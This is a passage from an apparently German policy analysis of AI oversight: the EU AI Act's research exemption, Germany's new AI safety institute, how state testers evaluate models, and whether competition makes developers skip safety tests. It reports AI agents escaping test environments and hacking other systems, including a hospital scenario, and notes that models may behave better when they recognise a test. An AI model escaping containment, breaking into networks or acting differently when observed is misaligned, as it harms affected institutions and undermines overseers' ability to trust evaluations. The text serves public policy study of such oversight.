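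The Federal Network Agency could accept the hospital's complaint but probably couldn't pursue it. Its powers cover AI systems sold or used in the EU, and the hospital did not use the agent that broke into its systems. A lawyer might argue that the AI Act also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in Europe. That rule is meant for companies that run their AI abroad and use the results in Europe, so it would be difficult to apply it to an accidental break-in. The agency could help most by sending what it knows to the AI Office.

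If the hospital had instead bought the agent and it had then malfunctioned, a German authority would have jurisdiction and could demand documents or order the system off the market. Which authority depends on details such as whether the agent counts as part of a medical device. For a university hospital owned by a federal state, it would probably be the state's own authority, which could not fine the hospital.

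Prosecutors can act even though the company is in California, because the damage occurred in Germany. Their difficulty is proving intent, because German law punishes unauthorized access to data, the alteration of data and computer sabotage only if they are intentional. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company at least recognized that a break-in was possible and accepted it. A test engineer who trusted a badly built barrier was careless, which is not enough for these offences.

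If a patient died, negligence could be enough, but proof would still be hard, and prosecutors would depend on American authorities for evidence from the company's computers. After a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf University Hospital in 2020, an ambulance had to take a patient to another city, and the patient died. Prosecutors investigated negligent homicide but could not establish that the delay had caused the death.

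Of the four bodies, only the AI Office could demand the test records from the developer, examine the model and threaten a fine large enough to matter. It is uncertain whether the law allows it to do so in this case.

### The research exemption and the Commission's plans

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exemption is reasonable, since a university should be able to experiment without a compliance department, and a developer can hardly find a model's faults without testing it.

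The hospital's case is not clearly a laboratory test or a real-world test. The developer would say that it ran a laboratory test and had an accident. It never planned a test in a hospital, and the law defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. On this reading, the test stays exempt even though the agent escaped from the laboratory and caused real damage.

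The Commission could argue that two of the law's rules make more sense if the law covers some activity before a model's release. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from a model's development, not just from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks once it is clear that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before release.

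Which model was in the test matters more, because the exemption covers only the time before a model's release. If the agent ran on a model that the company already sells in Europe, the developer has duties for that model, including reporting serious incidents, and would struggle to claim that everything that happened was research. If it ran on an unreleased successor, the exemption's wording favours the developer. The AI Office might then have to show that the new model is just a version of the old one, and companies decide when to give a model a new name.

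Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers were already arguing that the research exemption meant the law did not cover such tests.

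A formal investigation would force the Commission to take a position on what the exemption covers, though it would not mean that either company has broken the law. A company that disagrees could go to the European courts, where a judgment may take years. Until then, a supervisor would have to work with a power disputed by the most important companies it applies to, and the companies could not be sure which incidents they must report.

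German authorities cannot open such a case themselves, because only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They can contribute evidence if German computers were among the targets.

### Which demands needed a new law

The effective supervision Schulz called for depended more on money than on legislation. The Federal Network Agency already has all four powers over the systems it supervises, but it lacks experience and has to recruit specialists at civil service pay before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The government must review the structure by the end of January 2028 and again by July 2029, and the second review has to include the authorities' own views of their resources. The high-risk rules will have been in force for less than two months by the first deadline, which is early to judge how well the structure works.

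More staff would not resolve the concern about independence, because it would not change who sits in the chamber for police and border AI. If the critics are right about EU law, the Bundestag has to amend the act. It would also need to amend the gentler rules for public bodies if a majority wanted the agency to be as strict with a tax office as with a company.

Brantner wanted a supervisory body, and one with strong legal powers over the largest developers has existed in Brussels since August 2026. The EU would have to change the AI Act to give a German authority the same powers over those developers' models. But the Act does not stop the German government from adding expertise by hiring people who can examine advanced models with a developer's cooperation.

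The cabinet could adopt the protection plan she asked for without a new law. It could decide who contacts whom when an AI agent is found in a hospital network, and then ask the Bundestag for any new powers the plan turns out to need.

Whether EU law addresses Schätzl's worry about skipped safety checks depends on the outcome in Brussels. Companies must test models that are on the market, and the Commission can enforce that duty. The duty may not cover models that companies are still testing or keep for their own use. If the courts read the exemption broadly, only the EU legislature can extend the duty to those models, and the German government would have to argue there for stricter rules after supporting a simpler AI Act in the first half of 2026.

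## A state body that can examine the most capable models

Germany opened the AI Safety and Security Institute Deutschland in Berlin on 31 August 2026, less than four weeks before Brantner asked for a supervisor that could deal with developers on equal terms. The institute partly fits that description because it was set up to examine advanced models, but it cannot give developers orders.

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and advises the government, usually without power to punish anyone. If its testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, they can tell the developer and a minister, but they cannot order a change or impose a fine, as a regulator could.

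### What equal terms would require

A developer works with a new model for weeks or months before customers see it. A state body that gets the model on release day starts at the same time as the attackers, so it needs access earlier. It also needs more than the customer version, which refuses many dangerous requests. Attackers sometimes get around these refusals, so testers have to know what the model can do without them.

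Testing also takes a lot of computing power. An agent may work on one task for hours, and testers have to repeat the task many times. If they run the tests on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see the tasks and prepare its next model for them.

Getting the best performance out of a model takes skill, and an inexperienced tester may call a model harmless because they used it badly. The state therefore needs people whom a leading developer would also hire, and it has to pay them accordingly. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) cites an industry report by the payroll platform Rise, which found that pay for AI safety specialists had risen by 45% since 2023.

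An excellent tester still needs a legal right to act on its findings. In the EU, the AI Office has that right for general-purpose models on the market.

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026), a position paper from June, also calls for testing on equal terms with developers, but by this it means technical competence. Bitkom wants the institute to stay out of the existing authorities' work, and its member companies have an obvious interest in a tester that cannot fine them. The Greens wanted stronger state powers in addition to technical competence.

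### What Germany has founded

Germany endorsed the idea of such institutes at an international meeting in Seoul in May 2024. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, a body of ministers under the chancellor, decided to set up the German institute. The next day Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, named the British institute as the model. According to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, Wildberger wanted world-leading experts who could quickly test new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and advise the government.

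The digital and interior ministries set up the institute together. In its first phase it is "virtual", meaning it relies on two existing authorities instead of an organisation of its own. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the BSI deals with cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency with safety more broadly.

The institute's tasks are to evaluate capable models, analyse AI's implications for security, advise the government, and build expertise and contacts abroad. According to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), the digital ministry cited recent safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks of losing control over models when it announced the launch. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mentions another task from the June decision,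 examining laws for emergencies, which would be useful for the protection plan Brantner demanded.

The scope of the institute's remit is less clear. The June decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since promised a broader institute in a second phase. The ministry also wants the institute to assess the opportunities of AI and to pass security findings on to companies and civil society. The proposals that Pralle and colleagues review would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as loss of control, to the remit.

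Pralle and colleagues would also include some specialised models that fall outside the AI Act's systemic-risk class, such as a genome-trained model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they warn that too broad a definition could overstretch the institute. With only a small staff, it would have to choose between examining such a model and examining the next general-purpose one.

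The announcement did not say how small the institute's staff is or give its budget, and by 1 September the two ministries had not answered a question about either. The BSI can draw on people in its Saarbrücken office. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025) put the staff there at about 30, with two units for AI. But they already had other work before the institute existed, including technical support for consumer protection.

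The institute's legal basis is also thin. It rests on the Security Council's decision and the powers of its two hosts, and the government has not decided on a permanent legal form. The institute itself cannot require a developer to hand over a model without a law that gives it the power to do so.

The institute is working, at least in a modest sense. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly said in early August that its core was already operating. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted that the official start came at the end of the month, without a photo call or much ceremony. By then the hosts were exchanging technical information with the AI Office and with partners in France and Britain. Neither Fame Systems nor Pralle and colleagues name a model the institute had examined.

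The Bundestag's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) reported on 12 October that the AfD had asked the government about the institute's specific tasks in a minor interpellation (21/8351). An answer (21/8727), very probably the reply to the AfD, followed two weeks later. The government said that it would build the institute step by step and had no concrete long-term plans yet for its organisation, staff or money, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). In July it had told parliament that it could not give details of the long-term legal structure. A gradual start is sensible for a new kind of authority, but it is hard to recruit world-leading experts without being able to tell them who will employ them in two years.

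In September, Marvin Schulz of the CDU/CSU said that the first steps towards effective supervision had been taken. He may have meant the institute, since he used the plural and it was the newest thing the government had to show. He more likely meant the implementing act, which he had steered through committee and which created supervision in the legal sense. The institute has no supervisory powers, but calling it a step towards supervision would be defensible because a regulator makes better decisions with better technical advice. Even so, it is less than Brantner was asking for.

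### The British institute as a yardstick

Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the science ministry and cannot order changes to a model or fine its developer. A 2025 paper in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, where interest groups file their submissions, credits it with recruiting respected international specialists very quickly. The paper argues for a German equivalent, so its praise may be generous, but the figures also show a large gap.

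| | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026 | 2023 |
| Host | BSI and Federal Network Agency, under two ministries | Science ministry |
| Staff | No figure published at the launch | More than 100 in 2025 |
| Yearly budget | No figure published at the launch | 66 million pounds, roughly 75 million euros |
| Pay | No special rules so far | Better than in the rest of the civil service |
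| Computing power | No special arrangement known | Priority access |
| Power to order or fine | None | None |

Most German proposals involve about the same budget. Bitkom wants at least 100 million euros for the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that. The government estimated that enforcing the AI Act would cost 49 million a year across all German authorities, so an institute of this size would cost about 50 percent more than the whole enforcement system. A deputy could reasonably question spending more on advice than on enforcement, but the institute would probably need the money for computing time and for staff whom the richest technology companies also want to hire.

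Funding alone would not attract those staff, because the ban on preferential treatment (*Besserstellungsverbot*) prevents bodies that depend on federal money from paying their employees more than the federal government pays comparable staff. Bitkom wants an exemption for the institute. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting it up as a GmbH (a limited company) owned solely by the federal government.

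Their example is SPRIND, a federal agency in this legal form that funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself whether to pay staff more when there are compelling reasons. It also lets the agency manage 30% of its yearly federal funding flexibly, by carrying money over into later years and moving it between projects. The same freedom could help a testing institute, because a new model may force it to change its plans in the middle of a budget year.

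SPRIND has these advantages because the Bundestag passed a law, and the institute would need one too, even if it became a company. The deputies who called for more control in September could therefore strengthen the state's expertise without waiting for the EU.

The location affects recruitment as well. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, to be close to the ministries, and has apparently left the second open. The Saarland wants the institute in Saarbrücken, which has a computer science university, several research centres and the BSI's AI units, and it offered to pay the rent for a while. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will have to advise ministries at short notice and sometimes discuss classified material. That is a fair reason to put the advisers in Berlin, but the testers do not need to work in the same building, and the people who already do this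 work for the BSI live in the Saarland.

### How a state evaluation works

If the developer of the Californian agent in the hospital example had invited the German institute to examine the model behind it before release, the two sides would first have had to agree on access. They would have had to decide which version the testers would get and for how long, whether its safeguards would be switched off, and who could read the results. These terms limit what the testers can find. Testers who get one week with the customers' version cannot say much about what an attacker could do in six months.

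"Could this model attack a hospital?" is too vague to test, so the testers then have to turn it into tasks they can score. They could build a copy of a hospital network on isolated computers, fill it with invented patient records and tell the agent to break in. They would score it on how far it gets, such as past the outer defences, to a password or into the admissions system. To interpret the score, they need to know how long a human expert would take to do the same job.

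This task measures what a criminal could do with the model, but not whether an agent would break in without being told to, which was the problem in the summer's incidents. To test that, the testers could give the agent a harmless job, leave a gap in the barrier around it and watch whether it goes through. A weaker model might go through the gap even if a very capable one does not.

One attempt proves little, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a model breaks into the practice network in one attempt out of ten on average, a single run would miss the danger nine times out of ten. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9^*n*, or about 65% for ten runs and 96% for thirty.

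The same arithmetic makes it much easier for a test to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. After thirty failures in a row, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in ten. But the rate could still be one in a hundred, and an attacker who made a thousand attempts would then succeed about ten times.

Somebody also has to read the records of the runs. The agent may have failed because a program crashed, or succeeded because the testers left a password where no real hospital would leave one. It may also have recognised the exercise as a test and behaved better than it would elsewhere. This last problem is the hardest to fix, because repeating the same test doesn't help.

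At the end, the institute writes a report. The developer would normally see a draft to correct errors and protect trade secrets, and the government would get a fuller version than the public. If the agent had reached the admissions system, the developer could strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, and the BSI could warn hospitals about the weak point. If the developer did nothing, the institute could only try to persuade someone with legal power to act.

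It is still unclear who that would be in Germany. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* ranks what happens after researchers find a serious risk as one of the most consequential open questions, well ahead of which city will host the institute.

### The argument for a German institute

Supporters of a German institute claim that the most capable models could do serious damage in Germany and that testing can reveal some of this danger in time. They add that the government cannot leave the testing to developers, who lose money when they delay a release, and that nobody else tests with Germany's interests in mind. They also assume that a German body could get access to the models and would report its findings honestly. If all of this is true, Germany should have an institute.

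The summer's incidents give some support to the claim about danger, and the claim about testing holds within the limits just described. If Schätzl is right about how competition affects developers, it is also hard to defend leaving the tests to them alone. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute.

### Whether the AI Office already does the work

German taxpayers already help fund the AI Office, so an opponent of a national institute can fairly ask why Germany should also pay for a body with none of that office's powers.

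Pralle and colleagues reply that the two bodies look for different things. The AI Office checks whether developers meet their duties under the AI Act, which defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. A weakness in software that only German authorities use might hardly matter for the EU market but still be urgent for Germany. The Federal Network Agency can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but it cannot decide when the Commission acts.

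This is a good reason for Germany to have people who can judge how a model could affect German networks, but a weaker one for a German laboratory to repeat every general test. If a model can break into a hospital in Lyon, it can probably break into one in Leipzig, and both governments could learn this from one good test. The German institute could add most by testing models against copies of the country's own critical systems, whose details the government may not want to share even with the EU.

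Germany's dependence on other countries is a stronger argument. Pralle and colleagues point out that until Germany has its own capacity, it relies largely on what partner institutes abroad choose to tell it. As a result, according to Bitkom, it lacks a detailed enough picture of what advanced models can do. A partner may share a conclusion but withhold the method, and without its own specialists the government cannot tell whether the conclusion is sound.

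### Whether 27 institutes would duplicate each other

If every EU member state followed the German plan at Bitkom's price, the institutes would cost about 2 billion euros a year in total. The 27 institutes would compete for the same few specialists. No developer would give 27 governments access to an unreleased model, because each additional tester delays the release and adds another place the model could leak from.

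Some repetition is useful. If British and German testers examine the same model with different tasks, one team may catch what the other missed, and a developer will find it harder to dismiss a finding that both make independently. That justifies two or three teams for the most important tests, but not one in each of the EU's 27 countries. Small countries would do better to send staff to a shared team. The institutes could also specialise. For example, one country could focus on power grids and another on biology.

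Duplication is also a risk inside Germany. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the University of Oxford and other institutions drew up a detailed concept for a national institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warned in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. He wants a shared structure that connects developers, researchers, industry and authorities such as the BSI. The virtual start fits this idea fairly well because it uses existing authorities, but it also causes the institute's biggest problem with access.

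### Whether developers would open their models

The institute can buy access to models already on sale, like any customer. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testers can download the model and run it on their own computers. They need the developer's goodwill mainly for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which they would most like to examine.

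Developers sometimes agree to give access voluntarily. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* notes that the British institute became known internationally for its extensive tests of security risks before release. A developer gets free expert testing and can tell customers about it. It may also hope that cooperation will make a law unnecessary. But Pralle and colleagues, citing recent reporting, note that even the British institute can find voluntary access hard to get. A German institute with no track record can expect more refusals.

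Its two hosts make this harder, because both have enforcement powers. A developer that shows the institute an embarrassing weakness might worry that the Federal Network Agency will use this to ask the Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute should perhaps share only general findings with its hosts, and nothing confidential that could be used against a particular developer. The AI think tank KIRA wants a similar separation. Its lobby register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025), calls for an independent scientific institute instead of a regulator.

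The separation has a serious drawback. If the testers discovered that a particular model could shut down hospitals, they would have to withhold that fact from the authorities best placed to act on it. Doctors face a similar conflict. They keep their patients' secrets but must report certain infectious diseases, and patients still go to them. The institute could promise confidentiality for ordinary weaknesses and name in advance the few dangers it would always report. Some developers would stay away, but the government would at least learn something about them from their refusal.

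A law requiring developers to let state testers examine models before release would avoid much of this bargaining, but only the EU could impose such a requirement for general-purpose models.

### Whether the institute could stay independent

A tester who needs the developer's permission to examine a model has a reason to soften criticism. After a harsh report, the developer might offer less time with the next model or none at all. It could avoid an open refusal by sending the model only two days before release. The institute's staff may also hope to work for the same company one day, and higher public pay only slightly reduces the temptation to be lenient.

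The institute can protect itself to some extent. It could sign agreements that cover several models, so that a developer cannot withdraw after one bad result. It could publish the terms of access with each report and list the tests it had no time to run. Access to several competing developers would also help, because a company that refused to admit the testers would stand out from its rivals. These measures work best when developers want to be associated with the institute, and the German institute does not yet have the reputation to attract them.

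Independence from the government also matters. The ministries want an adviser they can readily consult, and they have asked the institute to look for opportunities in AI as well as risks. In a GmbH, the federal government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Such control is proper for a body that spends public money, but a minister who had just announced a large contract with a developer could use it to delay an awkward report. The founding law could forbid instructions about test results, as the implementing act does for the Federal Network Agency's special chamber, while leaving the budget under government control.

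## Binding safety requirements and competition between developers

In September, Johannes Schätzl of the SPD blamed the risks of AI on a market that rewards powerful models more than safety checks. To get from that complaint to a law takes a few more steps:

1. The market rewards the developer with the most powerful model.
2. Careful testing costs money and delays the release.
3. When a model does harm, part of the harm falls on people who are neither its developer nor its customers.
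4. Developers left to themselves therefore test too little.
5. So the state must require them to test.

Schätzl's reported remarks cover only the first part of this argument. The Greens completed it in the motion they submitted a month later.

### How competition can discourage testing

In an invented example, two developers are about to release competing models. Each decides whether to test thoroughly or skip the tests. The table shows what one developer earns, and the same figures apply to the other.

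| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 5 |
| Developer skips the tests | 14 | 7 |

The developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival tests, and 7 instead of 5 if the rival skips. The rival reasons in the same way, so both skip and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a manager who would much rather test will probably skip, because if the rival skips, testing costs the company 2 and doesn't make the rival's model safer.

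The state can change these payoffs with a fine. Suppose it catches every developer that skips testing and fines it 5. Skipping then earns 9 against a rival that tests and 2 against one that skips, while testing earns 10 and 5, so testing is better in both cases. To ensure this, the fine has to exceed 4, the most a developer can gain by skipping. With a fine of 3, skipping would still be better against a rival that tests (11 instead of 10) but not against one that skips (4 instead of 5), so one developer would probably test while the other skipped and paid the fine.

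No authority discovers every violation. If it discovers half of them, a developer that cheats pays half the fine on average, so the fine must exceed 8. In general, the fine must exceed 4 divided by the chance of discovery. If that chance is one in ten, the fine must exceed 40, almost three times what a developer earns by cheating successfully.

This matters for the AI Act because the law caps fines. A developer with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros can be fined at most 600 million. If it gained 100 million by skipping a test, the AI Office would have to detect more than one in six such violations to deter it. If the gain were above 600 million, no permitted fine would deter it, although the AI Office could still order the model off the market. Doubling the share of violations detected deters as much as doubling the fine, so state spending on people who can recognise a badly tested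 model also strengthens enforcement.

The table contains only the developers' earnings. It omits the losses of others, such as a hospital that loses its admissions system to an attack. Because a developer does not bear those losses, it would have a reason to test too little even if it had the whole market to itself. Two developers who both want to earn 10 could in principle agree to test, if competition law allowed it, but they would agree on the amount of testing that suits them, and the hospital would have no say.

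Developers might not even need an agreement. They release one model after another, and if a company skips the tests today, its rival may do the same next time. The company would then gain 4 once and lose 3 with every later model, which leaves it worse off unless it values each round at less than four sevenths of the one before. This is a serious objection to Schätzl's argument, but it assumes developers can see whether their rivals have tested. It also fails if a company believes its next model will put it so far ahead that later rounds hardly matter, and people in a race for dominance are prone to believe that.

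### Whether the argument fits the AI industry

The AfD is an unlikely source of support for Schätzl's view that AI developers are in a race. In the party's motion 21/6354, *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* ("Bring Germany into the AI future"), Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2026) write that the large American companies have been racing for dominance since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They say these companies release new model versions about every six months and that the US government is spurring them on.

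The AfD deputies also mention Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up celebrated in 2023 as the German answer to ChatGPT. It has since stopped trying to build the leading language model and now builds specialised ones. Schätzl would expect a company that cannot keep up to drop out, but there is apparently also a market in which having the most powerful model matters less.

When developers release a new model every six months, the main drawback of testing is the delay, because an extra month of tests takes up a sixth of the time that a model is the company's newest. Developers would still do a good deal of testing without any law, such as checking whether a model writes faulty code, because a model that fails in front of customers is hard to sell. The claim that they test too little is most convincing for tests that mainly protect other people, such as checking whether a model could help someone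 break into a hospital.

Liability could give the developer its own reason to run that second kind of test. A 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence, if the product comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, and this defence would probably cover an agent that escaped from a test. The hospital could sue for negligence under ordinary German law, but it would have to prove what somebody did wrong in a test environment in California. Under either law, a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

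Concern for reputation only restrains developers when the public hears about what they do. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests, the European Commission asked questions. That is the right response from a regulator, but it could also lead other developers to disclose less unless the law requires them to report.

The incidents support Schätzl's argument less than they first seem to. They happened because the barriers around tests failed, not because the developers had simply skipped testing. A rule on how to isolate dangerous tests might have helped, but a rule that only required more testing would not have prevented the incidents and could have led to more of them.

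The government places more hope in customers. Digital minister Wildberger (2026) told the Bundestag on 20 March, in his speech *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, that trustworthiness was becoming the decisive competitive advantage in regulated fields such as health care, public administration and industry. "Safety is not a brake," he said. "Safety is our moat." In the invented example, a developer who skipped the tests would then lose business worth more than 4, which would deter it as well as a fine would.

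Wildberger may be right about software that a hospital buys, because the hospital answers to its patients and will want evidence that the software is safe. But he gave no figures, and he chose fields in which buyers care about safety partly because the law makes them. Customers also look after themselves first, so a bank that buys an AI agent has much more reason to ask whether the agent could damage the bank than what it could do to a hospital in another city.

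The state is also a large customer. Jünger and colleagues want the armed forces, the Federal Police and other security bodies to always weigh security against price when they buy IT and AI. Ministries could apply the same idea by requiring test results in their contracts, on behalf of other customers as well as themselves. This would not require a change to EU law, but it would affect only developers who want the contract.

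That leaves the developers' own safety frameworks, in which companies commit to certain tests and safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. These frameworks show that the companies take the danger seriously, and journalists can hold a company to what it has published. But the company can rewrite its framework. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, including that OpenAI would publicly acknowledge the change. Even so, by reserving the right to lower its standards when a rival does, OpenAI acknowledged the problem Schätzl describes.

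None of these alternatives covers harm to outsiders well, which is the best reason for a legal duty, but it does not settle what the duty should require. A duty to test achieves little unless the developer must also act on the results, because a developer could otherwise see an alarming result and release the model anyway. The AI Act already requires both testing and acting on the results for the most capable models on the market, at least in general terms, so the Greens have to show what they would add.

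### The Greens' motion 21/8810

The Bundestag reported on 29 October 2026 that the motion's two main demands for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI systems are stronger state control structures and binding safety requirements.

If the Bundestag adopted the motion, the government would come under political pressure to act, but no court could force it to. Developers would not have to change anything until a law followed.

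Germany could meet the demand for stronger control structures largely on its own. The Bundestag could fund more posts at the Federal Network Agency, give the new AI safety institute a legal basis and let it pay competitive salaries. These decisions would bind German ministries and authorities, and parliament could check compliance through the budget. They would affect developers only indirectly, because better-qualified officials would ask them harder questions.

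The demand for binding safety requirements is aimed at developers. Its German verb is *vorantreiben* (to drive forward), which fits what a national government can do here. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU, so Germany cannot simply add its own testing duty for these models. It would have to persuade the Commission to propose an amendment and then win majorities among the member states and in the European Parliament. The AI Office would enforce the amended rules for models, and national authorities would enforce them for the systems that companies build with those models.

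Lawmakers could strengthen the law by extending its duties to models that a developer is still testing or keeps for its own use, which the research exemption may leave out. They could set rules for isolating tests in which an agent tries to break into computers, or require outside testing before a model is released. They could also make parts of the EU's 2025 code of practice binding. The code describes in detail how developers can test their models and reduce the risks, but signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused.

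The reference to autonomous systems is a change in the Greens' position. In October 2025 they had asked the government only to examine AI agents and start a European discussion. A year later, after the summer's incidents, they were asking for binding requirements. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, although "increasingly autonomous" is hard to define in law. What a system can access matters at least as much as how independently it works, since a travel agent's booking program and a system that searches for gaps in a hospital's defences may both work through twenty steps without supervision.

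#### The first reading

Hausding announced a 30-minute debate for 13 November, half as long as the June debate on the AfD's motion, followed by referral to committee. Referral is routine and does not signal approval. The digital committee, which dealt with the Greens' earlier motion on AI, is the obvious place for this motion.

No parliamentary group has to vote on the substance at a first reading, so the votes and statements of the previous months indicate the motion's chances better than the referral does.

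The CDU/CSU has twice preferred existing structures to new ones, first in the implementing act and then in rejecting the Greens' motion of October 2025. It would probably say that the new institute needs time. The SPD has the hardest choice. Schätzl's argument leads fairly directly to binding requirements, but in June his group voted with its coalition partner and said that the government's bill already met the Greens' main aims. It could make a similar argument again and point to the government's support for common safety standards, which the Bundestag reported two days before the motion, although such standards do not have to be binding.

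The AfD will probably object to stronger control structures as bureaucracy, even though it asked the government about AI risks in October. The Left wants more staff for the supervisor and could support the motion. But it abstained on the Greens' previous motion, and it may find that a text on the most capable models leaves out its concerns about work and discrimination.

Agreement on general wording is a poor guide to how parties will vote. According to the Bundestag, The Left voted in committee against the coalition's June resolution for capable and uniform supervision, and the AfD and the Greens abstained. The Greens did so even though they had been asking for strong supervisors for months.

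The opposition doesn't have enough votes to pass the motion on its own in any case. It has 302 deputies and the coalition has 328, so at least 14 coalition deputies would have to change sides in a full chamber. The Greens may also have to wait for a decision. The committee took about eight months to make a recommendation on their October 2025 motion. At the same pace, motion 21/8810 would return to the chamber in the summer of 2027.

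### The case for speed and simple rules

Opponents of stricter rules usually have another kind of company in mind, like the one Wildberger described to the Bundestag in his March speech. He said a young founder from Munich had developed an AI that makes production processes up to 20% more efficient. The founder's first customer was in the United States, he said, because the legal framework there was faster and the product was simpler to put into use. He argued that if Germany tried to regulate away every risk in advance, others would set the standards, and Germans would have no chance to build their values into their own technology or products.

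The story is weak evidence. Wildberger named neither the company nor the rule that had held it back. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply in March 2026, and much of the software that makes factories more efficient would not count as high-risk anyway. Data protection law, negotiations with a works council or a slow purchasing department could equally explain why the customer was American.

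His wider point is stronger than his example. Countries that build AI influence how everyone else uses it, and Germany has little influence over models it only buys. A law can also lock in the wrong test. If lawmakers require a test that suits the models of 2026, developers will still be preparing their models for it in 2028, when the dangers may be different.

Wildberger said that good EU rules could be an advantage for a business location, and that companies needed to know quickly which authority was responsible for them. Under the bill, they would keep their existing contacts and could get their products assessed in time. He rejected an expensive "gold-rimmed" solution and said that the government was deliberately not creating an AI "super-authority" with huge overheads. Anyone who wanted to centralise supervision further would also have to respect the constitution.

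So when Brantner called for a supervisory body in September, the minister had already turned down something close to it six months earlier.

Simple laws can also serve safety, because companies that spend less on finding out which authority is responsible have more to spend on testing. Complicated laws burden small companies most. Suppose the paperwork for a new duty costs 200,000 euros. That is 10% of annual turnover for a start-up that takes in 2 million euros a year, but 0.001% for a developer that takes in 20 billion. A law meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from new competitors.

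The Greens can reasonably answer that their motion concerns powerful systems, which few German companies build. But this leaves out the German companies that build products on these models. They would suffer if developers raised prices or released new models later in Europe. A delay could also hurt security, because models that find software vulnerabilities help people fix them.

#### What businesses say about cost

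The digital association Bitkom has supported some supervision of AI. Before the 2025 election, Bitkom (2024) wanted Germany to apply the AI Act with little bureaucracy, but it also asked for authorities with enough money and staff. On the day of the vote on the implementing act, Bitkom welcomed the law because it gave companies more legal certainty. When Germany founded its AI safety institute, Bitkom acknowledged that AI brings new risks and said the institute should focus on systemic ones.

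Bitkom's most useful warning is that products needing a certificate can be delayed if the state has authorised too few testing organisations. This happened to manufacturers when the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, and Bitkom did not want it to happen again with AI. The Greens' proposal could delay all developers, including careful ones, if the law required outside tests before release and only a handful of people in Europe could carry them out. Lawmakers can avoid this by having testers trained before the requirement takes effect, but training takes years and needs funding.

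#### The AfD's objection

The AfD objects to the cost of supervision itself. Its deputy Robin Jünger spoke directly after Wildberger in March, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). He made the complaint about posts and costs that his group repeated in committee in June, and added that none of the money would go to research or to a single developer who wanted to create something new.

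His total of nearly 50 million euros a year matches the government's estimate, but his count of 43 federal posts excludes those at the BSI and elsewhere. The government's bill, in the version the Bundestag printed, also provides eight posts for ZITiS, a federal office that develops technology for the security authorities. They cost about 1.5 million euros a year, including equipment and overheads, plus a one-time 850,000 euros. Altogether there are at least 64 federal posts.

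Nearly 50 million euros a year is about 60 cents per inhabitant, and roughly what the government gives to five university AI centres. Jünger's figures cover only state spending, and companies' compliance costs could be far higher.

In the AfD's June motion, Jünger and colleagues call for cutting EU bureaucracy by at least 80%, or else replacing the EU with a new organisation that guarantees Germany access to the single market. They do not say which rules they would cut. They also want Germany to return to nuclear power, keep burning coal and lift sanctions on Russia, so that data centres have cheap electricity. They want insurers and pension funds to invest some of their money in start-ups. The motion mocks the national AI strategy as defensive and full of worry about "allegedly" discriminatory algorithms.

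Yet in the same motion, Jünger and colleagues call for ethical rules for the use of AI that apply without exception, and they want a human always to make the final decision. Rupp, who spoke only of risks in September, is the motion's second signatory. So the AfD has asked for binding limits on AI, though it does not name an authority to enforce them.

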